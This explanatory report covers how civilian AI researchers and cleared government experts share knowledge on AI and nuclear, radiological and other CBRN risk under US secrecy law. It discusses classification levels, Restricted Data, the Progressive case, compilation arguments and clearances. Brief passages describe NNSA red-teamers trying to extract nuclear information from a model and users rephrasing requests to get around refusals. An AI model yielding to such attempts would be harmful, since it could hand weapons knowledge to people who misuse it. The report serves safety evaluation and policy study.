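# How civilian researchers and military practitioners work together on AI and CBRN risk when information is classified

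## What is kept secret, and who knows what

Judging whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to obtain requires knowledge of both the weapons and advanced AI systems. Governments hold much of the knowledge about the weapons and keep a large part of it secret, so the civilian researchers who study the problem are usually not allowed to see that part. Companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about how advanced AI systems behave, and military practitioners usually lack it. These practitioners are the people who plan, operate or support military work, such as CBRN defence officers, nuclear command staff and weapons-laboratory scientists. How far the two groups can help each other depends on rules about who may tell what to whom. Most of the documented cases are American, and so are the rules and figures that follow unless another country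 is named.

### A question that neither group can answer alone

One question about any AI model is whether it could help a person without expertise build a radiological or nuclear weapon. Researchers call the ability a person gains from a model "uplift". A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make.

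Weapons-laboratory staff know which technical claims about nuclear weapons are true, which published accounts are wrong, and where an amateur's attempt would probably fail. Intelligence analysts know which groups have sought radioactive material and how far they got. CBRN defence officers know what a device would do to people and land, and what procedures their units would follow in response.

An AI company's staff know what went into the training data and what the company filtered out. They know how the model responds when a user rephrases a request it has refused, and how to run a trial in which one group works with the model and another without it. They may also hold records of what real users ask. Much of this is commercially confidential, so company staff, like military practitioners, are limited in what they can share.

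Neither group can assess the risk alone. The AI researcher can record that a model gave a long and fluent answer about weapon design, but cannot tell whether the answer is right. This matters because a confident wrong answer might set back someone trying to build a weapon. The laboratory scientist can judge the answer's accuracy, but does not know whether it is typical of the model or caused by one odd prompt. The scientist also cannot simply mark the researcher's transcript, because writing "correct" beside a sentence on weapon design would reveal the secret.

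The AI company Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, ran into this problem. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, in a top secret environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that after a year of such testing, the agency gave the company a "carefully curated" set of indicators for telling worrying conversations from harmless ones. The company could use these indicators, but they contained much less than the testers knew.

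### How information becomes classified

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its disclosure would damage national security. In the United States, the President sets most of the rules by executive order. The current one is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office, the government's watchdog for secrecy rules, publishes its text.

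The 2009 order appears to remain in force, although officials have talked of replacing it for years. In August 2025, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) named it as the governing text and said that a White House effort to overhaul the rules, begun in 2022, had led to no new policy. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), dated May 2026, describes structural reform as still to be done and mentions no successor to the order. In September 2026, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the system still runs almost entirely on executive order, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

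Under the order, an official may classify information only when four conditions hold together:

1. The official has "original classification authority", the power to classify something for the first time.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information belongs to one of eight subject categories, among them military plans and weapons systems, intelligence activities, the vulnerabilities of installations, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.
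4. The official expects that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure would be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The order has no scale for measuring these, which is the basis for Harper's complaint that most classification decisions are subjective. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, officials should leave it unclassified, and if there is significant doubt about the level, they should choose the lower one. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or to spare an agency embarrassment.

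Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and people to whom they delegate the power in writing, may make the first decision to classify information. For fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 such delegations to the Information Security Oversight Office: 694 at Top Secret, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. An official normally sets classification to end after ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. The 25-year limit has two exceptions, the identity of human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, so the secrets that matter most to CBRN research are among the least likely to become public over time.

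Almost everyone else who stamps a document does "derivative classification". Anyone who summarises, extracts or restates secret material must carry its markings over into the new document, and needs no authority of their own to do so. Most follow a classification guide, which is an agency's list of what is secret on a given subject, at which level and for how long. The last published counts, which Harper cites, are from 2017, when there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The oversight office has published no government-wide total since, because the agencies' data were poor.

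The officer or laboratory scientist a civilian deals with usually did not decide what is secret and has no power to relax the restrictions. He or she is applying a guide, and the guide may be bad, so a civilian who is refused information cannot tell whether the refusal protects something dangerous or results from someone's error. The oversight office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in fiscal year 2024 and found all but one deficient in some respect. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. Nine guides are a small sample, and none came from the nuclear weapons laboratories. However, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made a similar complaint about the Pentagon in a memo of 5 October 2026, which ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification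 Pilot* describes. He blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", and ordered a trial of AI-aided classification tools within 180 days.

The order leaves some room for cooperation. Authors must mark each portion of a document as classified or unclassified. If the classified part is small, they should, when practicable, move it into a classified addendum so that the rest can circulate. A weapons laboratory that wanted to help AI researchers could write its findings in this form from the start.

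### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. A clearance alone does not give access. The order also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know, the rule that a cleared person sees only the secrets that his or her task requires.

A person has a need-to-know only if someone in the executive branch determines that they require specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A researcher's own question, however urgent, does not meet this test until an agency adopts it as part of its work. The order allows agencies to waive the requirement for historians and certain former officials, but it has no waiver for safety research. It also allows agencies to disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency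 that threatens life.

For the most sensitive subjects, agencies add compartments. A special access program places extra restrictions on one class of information and limits access to a small number of people. Only a few senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. Under the order, they should do so only if a statute requires it, or if the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal rules are too weak. Intelligence agencies also keep information about their sources and methods in compartments, and this is known as sensitive compartmented information. Two people with Top Secret clearances may therefore be unable to discuss their work with each other. An AI specialist whom NNSA clears to test one model does not thereby gain access to what the intelligence agencies know about people trying to build a weapon,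 although an estimate of the risk would need both the test results and that intelligence.

Leaked information stays classified, and the people bound to protect it must still do so after it has been published elsewhere. A cleared scientist may therefore have to decline to discuss a page that the AI researcher has open on a laptop. The reason for declining is that an insider's confirmation makes a leaked claim more valuable, though people outside the system tend to see the refusal as stubbornness.

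### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the executive order expressly does not override. Congress created the category of Restricted Data in a 1946 act, and the 1954 act kept it in revised form. The term now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Officials have declassified most data on civilian power reactors, so the data still restricted mainly concerns weapons and how to make the material for them.

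Under the executive order, information is open until an official with the right authority classifies it. Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from the moment it exists because of its subject alone, which lawyers call "born secret". It stays secret, with no end date, until the government declassifies it. The statutory definition does not mention who produced the data, so a private person or a machine might produce some without any contact with the government.

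Formerly Restricted Data, a related category, is still classified despite its name. It covers information such as the numbers and locations of weapons, which the energy and defence departments have jointly moved out of Restricted Data because it concerns military use.

### Information that is unclassified but not free

Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is government information that is not classified but that officials may share only under limits called for by a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. Details of security arrangements at nuclear sites, for example, are CUI. Recipients need a lawful government purpose but no clearance, though some kinds of CUI carry further limits, such as a bar on foreign recipients. Information from a private body can be CUI only if the body creates or holds it on the government's behalf. A think tank's study might be CUI if it was done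 under a Pentagon contract, but not if the think tank did it independently.

CUI was meant to standardise the markings that each agency had invented for itself. At the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, 50 per cent of agencies had finished their CUI policy, 45 per cent were still working on it and 5 per cent did not comply. The defence and energy departments had finished, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was aiming for the end of 2029. A researcher who works with several agencies is likely to find that they treat the same document differently.

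A CUI marking does not by itself exempt a record from freedom-of-information requests. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a Pentagon legislative proposal that would let the defence secretary withhold such information. If Congress agreed, analysts who work from released defence records would lose part of their material, although none of it would have met the test for Confidential, the lowest classification level.

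Export controls are a separate body of law from classification, and civilians encounter them more often. The State Department's arms regulations cover military technology, the Commerce Department's regulations cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, and an Energy Department rule covers assistance to foreign nuclear activities. In all of them, "export" includes more than shipping goods abroad. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, usually called a "deemed export". Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum generally do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

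AI teams are international, so the rule affects them. Suppose a retired weapons engineer briefs a company's safety team on the engineering of a controlled component without using any classified material. If one listener is in the country on a work visa, the engineer may need a licence before speaking. The controls do not cover published information, so careful speakers at such meetings keep to what is already in print.

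### The rule that protects open research

National Security Decision Directive 189 limits secrecy in fundamental research. President Reagan issued it in September 1985 after a dispute over Soviet use of American university science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary work and industrial development. The products of such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and it should place no restrictions on unclassified federally funded research beyond those in statutes. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive. The classification order similarly bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation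 to national security.

The protection has gaps. The directive is presidential policy, and its exception for statutes means that the Atomic Energy Act and export control law still apply. The protection also covers only research intended for publication. A university group that gives a sponsor the right to block its paper can lose the fundamental-research exemption in export law, and with it the freedom to include foreign students on the project. An AI company's internal safety tests probably do not qualify, because the company never meant to publish them.

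| Category | What triggers it | Who may see it | Can private work fall under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | An authorised official expects damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage from disclosure | People with a clearance to that level, a nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know | Only if the government owns or controls it, or someone produced it for the government |
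| Special access program | A senior official finds an exceptional threat to the information, or a statute requires the program | A small group that the program admits | On the same condition |
| Restricted Data | The subject: nuclear weapons and the material for them | People with a clearance for nuclear data and need-to-know | Yes, in the government's view; the courts have not settled it |
| CUI | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires safeguards | People with a lawful government purpose, within any further limits | Only if someone creates or holds it for the government |
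| Export-controlled technology | A control list covers it, or the exporter knows of a weapons use | US citizens and permanent residents; other foreign nationals under a licence or exemption | Yes |
| Fundamental research | Researchers ordinarily publish work of this kind | Anyone | Yes; most university science belongs here |

### Britain and NATO

Britain has used three classification levels since 2014: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Official covers most of the ordinary business of government. Staff add the word "Sensitive" where a leak would do more harm, and that marking is roughly equivalent to American CUI. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, it is a crime for anyone, including private individuals, to disclose information that might harm the security of nuclear sites or material, if they intend to harm that security or are reckless about it.

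NATO has four classification levels, which from highest to lowest are Cosmic Top Secret, NATO Secret, NATO Confidential and NATO Restricted. It also uses the marking Atomal for nuclear information that the United States or Britain has shared with the alliance. NATO relies on each member state to clear its own people. The United States treats NATO documents it receives in confidence as foreign government information, and officials must presume under the US executive order on classification that a leak of such information would do damage. An American official therefore has a harder case to make for showing a civilian an ally's information than for showing them an American secret.

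### Sorting the opening question

Much of the question about the AI model and the untrained builder is open to anyone. Researchers may publish how often a model refuses nuclear requests and how easily users get around the refusals. They may test the model on textbook physics, or compare how people perform with and without it on harmless stand-in tasks. They may also argue from the public record that lack of material stops most would-be nuclear builders more than lack of knowledge does. The radiological half of the question is more open than the nuclear half, because hospitals and industry use strong radioactive sources every day and a radiological weapon doesn't require designing a nuclear explosive. Officials may still classify the weak points of the sites that hold these sources.

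Other parts of the work require a clearance and an agency willing to find that the researcher has a need-to-know. The clearest example is judging whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct. Researchers also need this access to learn which steps laboratory scientists consider hardest, to see current intelligence on people trying to make weapons, and to know the limits of the detectors meant to catch them.

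Even specialists are unsure whether some information is classified. A model may combine harmless public facts into something that no single source contained, and officials call the combination a compilation when it reveals something secret. The executive order covers compilations only where the government owns or controls the information, which it normally does not in the case of a conversation on a private laptop. The definition in the Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. An uncleared researcher who writes test questions on nuclear weapons therefore cannot be sure of avoiding classified information, and an official who knows what is classified may be unable to explain it. A clearance would not settle how much uplift the model gives, either. A laboratory can establish that an answer is right, but classified files are unlikely to show whether a novice could use it in a garage without the nuclear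 material.

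## When openly produced work becomes restricted

Secrecy rules can apply to a civilian who has never held a clearance or seen a classified document, either because the work concerns nuclear weapons or because officials object to how it combines public facts. Both problems are older than AI, but a model can now write technical text without an expert's help and search thousands of public documents for a pattern.

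### Secret from creation

The rule that nuclear weapon data is secret from its creation also applies to amateurs. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. They write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

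A person can break the Act by communicating such data with intent to injure the United States, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the country or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Working out the data is not in itself an offence. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the Act, so the government can act before publication.

Government lawyers argued in a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal that Congress intended the rule to keep new nuclear information confidential until officials could assess its importance.

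### United States v. Progressive

The main test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, wrote an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and collected public material. He said he wanted to let ordinary citizens form their own opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor wanted to show that the secrecy system did not work.

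The dispute began on 27 February, when the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Two senior officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. One of them met the magazine's staff on 2 March and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine declined, and its lawyer announced on 7 March that it would publish unless the government quickly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day.

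In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, federal district judge Warren (1979) granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that barred publication of the disputed passages while the case continued. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. He accepted that some of the material was already public, but found that the article also contained non-public concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe had said the same in an affidavit for the government. The judge did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

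He then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair, but wrongly allowing it might help to cause a nuclear war, and that damage would be permanent. This comparison is a weak basis for a general rule because it would justify almost any restriction if the imagined harm were large enough, however unlikely.

That day, the judge had proposed to both sides that a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer, all with clearances, try to settle the wording within ten days. He had said he would issue the injunction if either side refused, and he did.

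The defendants later asked the court to lift the injunction, arguing that new publications had put the key concepts in the public domain, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The government eventually dropped the case because others had published the information, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Christianson, in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, adds that continuing it would have meant a massive and probably unpopular legal fight with the press. The article, which had missed the magazine's May issue, came out in November.

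Even then the government did not concede that the material was harmless. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a contemporary press report, describes a preliminary inquiry into possible criminal violations of the Act. A lawyer for the magazine warned that the inquiry would lead future writers to censor themselves.

Because the government withdrew its case, no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to silence someone who has worked out weapon data from open sources, or how widely a fact must circulate before it stops being secret. Judge Warren also held that the threatened harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act. If other courts agreed, the government could seek to stop publication in fields that have no such statute. The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren that similar disputes might arise over recombinant DNA.

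### Text that an AI model writes

Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold someone liable for communicating Restricted Data if an AI model gave out nuclear weapon instructions, even if the model had assembled them from public sources. In their analysis, a company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filtering is very difficult with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the model's numerical parameters). The weights themselves, or those that hold the nuclear information, might be secret from the moment of training, and the company could not recall them after release.

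The "reason to believe" requirement might not protect developers much. Zhang and Henderson read Judge Warren as having more or less inferred the magazine's state of mind from his finding that the article was harmful. They suggest that a court could infer an AI company's state of mind in the same way, especially if the company had already warned in public about such risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. That would be perverse, because a company that tested nothing and published no warnings would be in a better legal position than a candid one.

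Their estimate of a "high chance" is probably too high. They acknowledge that a preliminary ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts. The judge also relied on a finding that Morland's description was more accurate and complete than anything in print, whereas a model's answer may be fluent but wrong. It is also unclear who "communicates" when a model replies to a user. It could be the company, or the user who extracted the answer and passed it on.

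The Constitution is another obstacle to restricting such work. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects a language model's text when a person uses the model as a tool. They regard classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Yet they also treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for giving an agency the power to classify AI research.

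AI also complicates the reasoning of the 1979 *Progressive* ruling. Judge Warren gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions. If a widely available model could do that work, the ruling would not settle whether the result could still be restricted. A publisher could argue that the result was already public in practice. The government could reply that the danger had grown, because many more people could now produce it.

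A researcher who tests a model's nuclear safeguards could communicate Restricted Data by emailing a transcript to a colleague or printing it in an appendix. Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to publish thresholds and a clear route to official evaluation, because private conversations with officials may suit a few large companies but not smaller developers. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest intervening further downstream.

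### Compilation

Outside the nuclear field, the government's main rule on combined facts is in the executive order on classification. Under the text published by the Information Security Oversight Office, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

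Suppose a military base keeps an unclassified list of road closures, a staff rota and a schedule of vehicle inspections. None is sensitive alone, but together they might show when weapons move. An official could classify a document that combined them and leave the three originals unclassified. That would not stop a private author from using public sources to work out the same information.

In the *Progressive* case, government lawyers argued that officials could classify publicly available information once someone had combined it in a sufficiently dangerous form. They relied on the Atomic Energy Act, but officials now make a similar argument about subjects the Act does not cover, saying that AI has made it easier to combine facts.

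The argument has some basis. Judge Warren mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few people could have done that, but if models can make such inferences on request, facts that were safe because nobody had the time or skill to connect them may become less safe.

### The removal of the weapons-test reports

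On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. Congress created the office in 1983 to check whether weapons work before the military buys them in quantity. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the official reason, which is that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card that the government issues only after an FBI background check.

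Critics replied first that the removal was illegal. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the defence secretary on 12 August, citing a statute under which the testing director must give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no distribution controls (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) pointed to another law that requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. The Pentagon's statement about operational security does not explain how officials could set these duties aside.

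Critics also distrusted the motive. In 2025 the defence secretary had cut the office's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a budget analyst called it "suspicious" to gut the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that officials under President Biden had tried to mark the reports as controlled unclassified information (CUI) and gave up after a public backlash, so the wish to restrict them predates the argument about AI.

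Officials with a poor motive can still be right about a risk, so none of this shows that the stated reason is false. The way they carried out the removal casts more doubt on it. On 17 August, POGO found that the reports were still on the same public website and only the links to them were gone. Anyone who had the address of a file, or found it with a search engine, could still open many of them. An office that seriously feared automated collection would have removed the files first. POGO has since posted its own copies.

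### The F-35 report

Earlier that summer the Pentagon had withheld GAO's annual review of the F-35 fighter programme. Defence officials decided that the assessment, dated 25 June 2026, contained CUI, so only its title is public, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20 years* (2026). GAO has reviewed the programme every year since 2005, and the GAO director in charge said that this had never happened to one of the agency's acquisition reviews. Congress's four defence committees did receive the report.

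The Pentagon has not said which information required protection, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*, so outsiders cannot tell whether compilation was the concern. The previous edition gives an idea of what the public lost. It found that the manufacturer delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days, according to Allison (2026) in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*. Allison also reports that Britain, which flies the F-35, had not received the new edition at its defence ministry by September. Pugliese (2026) reports in *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?* that Canada plans to buy the F-35 and that its defence department would not say whether it had received the report.

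Another audit of the same aircraft, GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), came out the same month and stayed public. It shows that the share of time the jets could fly at least one of their missions had fallen since 2021. An adversary would presumably find that at least as useful as a list of late deliveries. The withheld report may have contained more sensitive passages, but officials could have removed them and released the rest.

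### How far the compilation argument goes

Restriction is most defensible when officials can name the secret that the combined facts would reveal and can still withhold some of those facts. For example, officials might be justified in classifying a passage in a new report that describes an unrepaired fault in a missile defence radar, if nobody outside the programme knew of the fault and a reader could combine it with published radar locations. The case for removing reports that have been online for up to 25 years is much weaker, because any foreign intelligence service that wanted them has had ample time to copy them. Removing them mainly affects citizens, journalists and researchers who have not made copies.

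The argument has no clear limit because it applies the restriction to individual facts instead of to a compilation of them. Under the executive order, an official assesses what a particular compilation reveals. With the test reports, officials withheld individual facts because someone else might combine them into a profile. Almost any fact about a weapon could contribute to such a profile. Whether it does depends on what other information the reader has, and no official can list all of that. Once the test reports are unavailable, a determined reader will turn to GAO audits, budget papers, accident investigations and congressional testimony, and the same reasoning then applies to each of those.

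Better AI makes the problem worse, because a document that was safe to publish last year may become "dangerous" this year when a new model is better at drawing inferences. If officials followed the policy consistently, they would have to withdraw more of the public record each time AI improved. This would hurt auditors and independent researchers, who can use the same models to find defects and waste.

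Officials could test the claim by giving a commercial model the public reports, asking it for a vulnerability profile, and having cleared specialists judge whether the result contains anything that meets the standard for classification. If it did, they could repeat the test without the reports to see whether removing them made any difference. The Pentagon does not mention any such test in its published explanation. Until officials run one, outsiders have little reason to accept the claim for a whole archive, though it may well be true of particular passages.

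### What a researcher can do before publishing

A researcher who has never held a clearance generally has no duty to submit work to the government. Some precautions are still worthwhile, although they all have drawbacks.

The easiest precaution is to record the public source of every technical claim, with the date, and to save a copy in case the page disappears. The record helps answer a suspicion that someone leaked a secret. It takes time to make, and the researcher needs to store it carefully because it could guide someone else through the same compilation. It is also no defence against the claim that nuclear weapon data is secret from creation, because under that rule the origin does not matter. Working from open sources does not prevent disputes with officials either. Theodore Postol, who had filed an affidavit for *The Progressive*, discovered this in the later dispute over Patriot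 missile performance. If a claim came from an AI model, there may be no source to record, and the researcher then has to find one independently or leave the claim out.

It also helps to mark which statements come from a document and which the author deduced. An editor or official who objects to one deduction can then ask the author to cut only that passage. But the marking also shows a hostile reader exactly what is new. Sometimes the author can publish a conclusion and omit the reasoning behind it, but readers then cannot check the work. Judge Warren saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy, but Morland thought it did. For most studies of AI risk, the judge's view seems better, because readers need to know how often a model gave dangerous answers but can usually do without the answers themselves.

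Asking for a review is the riskiest precaution. *The Progressive* was in court ten days after it sent its article to the Department of Energy. Day made matters harder by asking about the article's accuracy, because an official cannot verify weapon data without confirming a secret. Asking whether the agency objects to specific passages would be more sensible, but even that request gives the government time to act before publication. If officials tell an author that a text would harm the country, the author will also find it hard to deny having had "reason to believe" it would.

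For anything close to nuclear weapon design, a researcher should therefore see a lawyer before contacting the agency or sending the draft to anyone else. A request is less risky on other subjects, because officials have no comparable statute for stopping a private author. Biologists have sometimes withheld findings voluntarily. An agency may also decline to comment or take months to reply, and its silence is not permission.

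## Security clearances and cleared advisory bodies

A civilian can get a clearance to see classified information only if a government agency, or a company that already does classified work for one, requests it and shows that a particular job requires it. Most civilians who advise on CBRN weapons therefore get access through an institution with standing arrangements to sponsor clearances. That institution largely determines what they see, how long their access lasts and what they can publish.

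### From sponsor to secure room

The sponsor has the candidate fill in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, foreign relatives, debts, drug use and police records. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers and may interview people who know the candidate. An adjudicator then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for nuclear weapons data: Q (roughly equivalent to Top Secret) and L (roughly equivalent to Secret).

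The successful candidate signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement and can then read secret material, but only in approved places. Intelligence kept in compartments must be read in a guarded room where phones and laptops are not allowed. An AI researcher there cannot run code from the office, look something up on the open internet or take notes home without a security officer's approval. Need-to-know still applies, and the official in charge of the project decides which files the researcher's task requires.

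Some obligations continue after the job ends. The basic nondisclosure agreement requires people to protect what they learned and to ask if they are unsure whether something is classified. The agreement for compartmented intelligence adds lifelong prepublication review. Before publishing any writing that might draw on such intelligence, including fiction, signatories must submit it for official review. The government agrees to reply within 30 working days. Agencies also add their own rules, so a candidate should ask for the exact forms before accepting access.

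### How long it takes, and who is left out

Most outside researchers who get a clearance do so as contractors. For contractors' staff, a first Top Secret clearance now takes 243 days on average and a first Secret clearance takes 197, according to official figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers. For the Top Secret clearance, it takes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

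Other official figures show much shorter times because they measure something else. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees government vetting, reports 60 days for cases that include Top Secret and 40 for those that include Secret in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). These figures cover only the investigation, for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Government-wide averages for the whole process are a poor guide for contractors because they also include very many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains. Even so, the government-wide average for Top Secret was 205 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*.

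The wait could grow, since the council counted 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. An eight-month wait is a serious obstacle in AI work because the company may have replaced the model by the time the expert is allowed to assess it. People who hold a clearance can move between posts within the Pentagon in about two days, so an agency in a hurry has good reason to choose someone already cleared over someone who knows more about AI.

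Foreign nationals are the largest group that the rules exclude. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) warns that crisis work will often need clearances that only US citizens can get, and that many AI experts in America are not citizens. In rare cases an agency can give a non-citizen with a scarce skill limited access to information up to Secret, but not to Restricted Data. British weapons scientists see some American nuclear data under the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement, but that agreement alone does not give a British academic access. British vetting places more weight on residence, and candidates normally need to have lived in the country for five years to get regular access to Secret material and ten years for Top Secret.

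Citizens may also be unable to get a clearance. A researcher at a small charity, for example, may have no sponsor. Adjudicators weigh close family ties abroad and recent drug use, either of which can delay or block an application. Some researchers decline a clearance to stay free to publish.

### The institutions that hold access

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is usually a private non-profit research body that works for a US agency under a long-term agreement. Federal rules give these centers access to government data that ordinary contractors do not get. In return, the centers must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with companies for most work. For these reasons, some people have proposed that FFRDCs check AI companies' evaluations. Civilian researchers can work with an FFRDC as employees or consultants.

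The centers remained largely intact through 2025 and 2026. MITRE, a non-profit that runs several of them, has one contract with a face value of more than $5 billion that lasts until September 2028, according to Defense Daily. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, is also an FFRDC, although the consortium that runs it includes companies. It was still listed in the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) in July.

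JASON is a group of about 70 scholars, mostly university scientists, who study technical questions for the government and then return to their ordinary jobs. Its members choose new members. MITRE has provided staff, secure rooms and computers for the group under a Pentagon contract. In March this year, JASON delivered a study on the ageing of plutonium in nuclear weapons to NNSA.

JASON's position since the summer is less clear. The MITRE contract was due to expire on 27 August, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a May 2026 notice on the contracts site HigherGov. When MITRE won the contract in 2021, Defense Daily gave the end date as 30 September. Both dates have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a successor. However, HigherGov also lists a one-year Pentagon order for JASON support, placed in March 2026 and worth up to $7 million, which may carry the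 work into 2027.

The Pentagon's advisory boards changed most. A memo of 7 March 2025 paused them for a 45-day review (Bertuca, *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards*, 2025). On 23 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the service of all members of the boards under review, with case-by-case exceptions. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that he wanted "fresh thinking to drive bold changes".

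The Pentagon has since rebuilt several boards. It re-established the Defense Policy Board in August 2025 with up to 20 seats (Bertuca, 2025, *Defense Policy Board renewed*). In January 2026 Hegseth merged the roughly 70-year-old Defense Science Board with the newer Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) describes the change as a move towards speed and clarity. ExecutiveGov reports that the merged board had 33 members after appointments in May. The Air Force appointed 14 people to its own scientific board in July.

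The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended its science and technology advisory committee and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, both listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Terminates All Advisory Committee Members*. The administration closed more than 100 panels of outside experts across the government, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

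The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the government on science. An agency pays for a study, and the Academies choose the committee. Federal law requires them to name the members publicly and to publish the report, or an abbreviated version if parts are secret. The Academies have received less federal money since 2025 but still operate.

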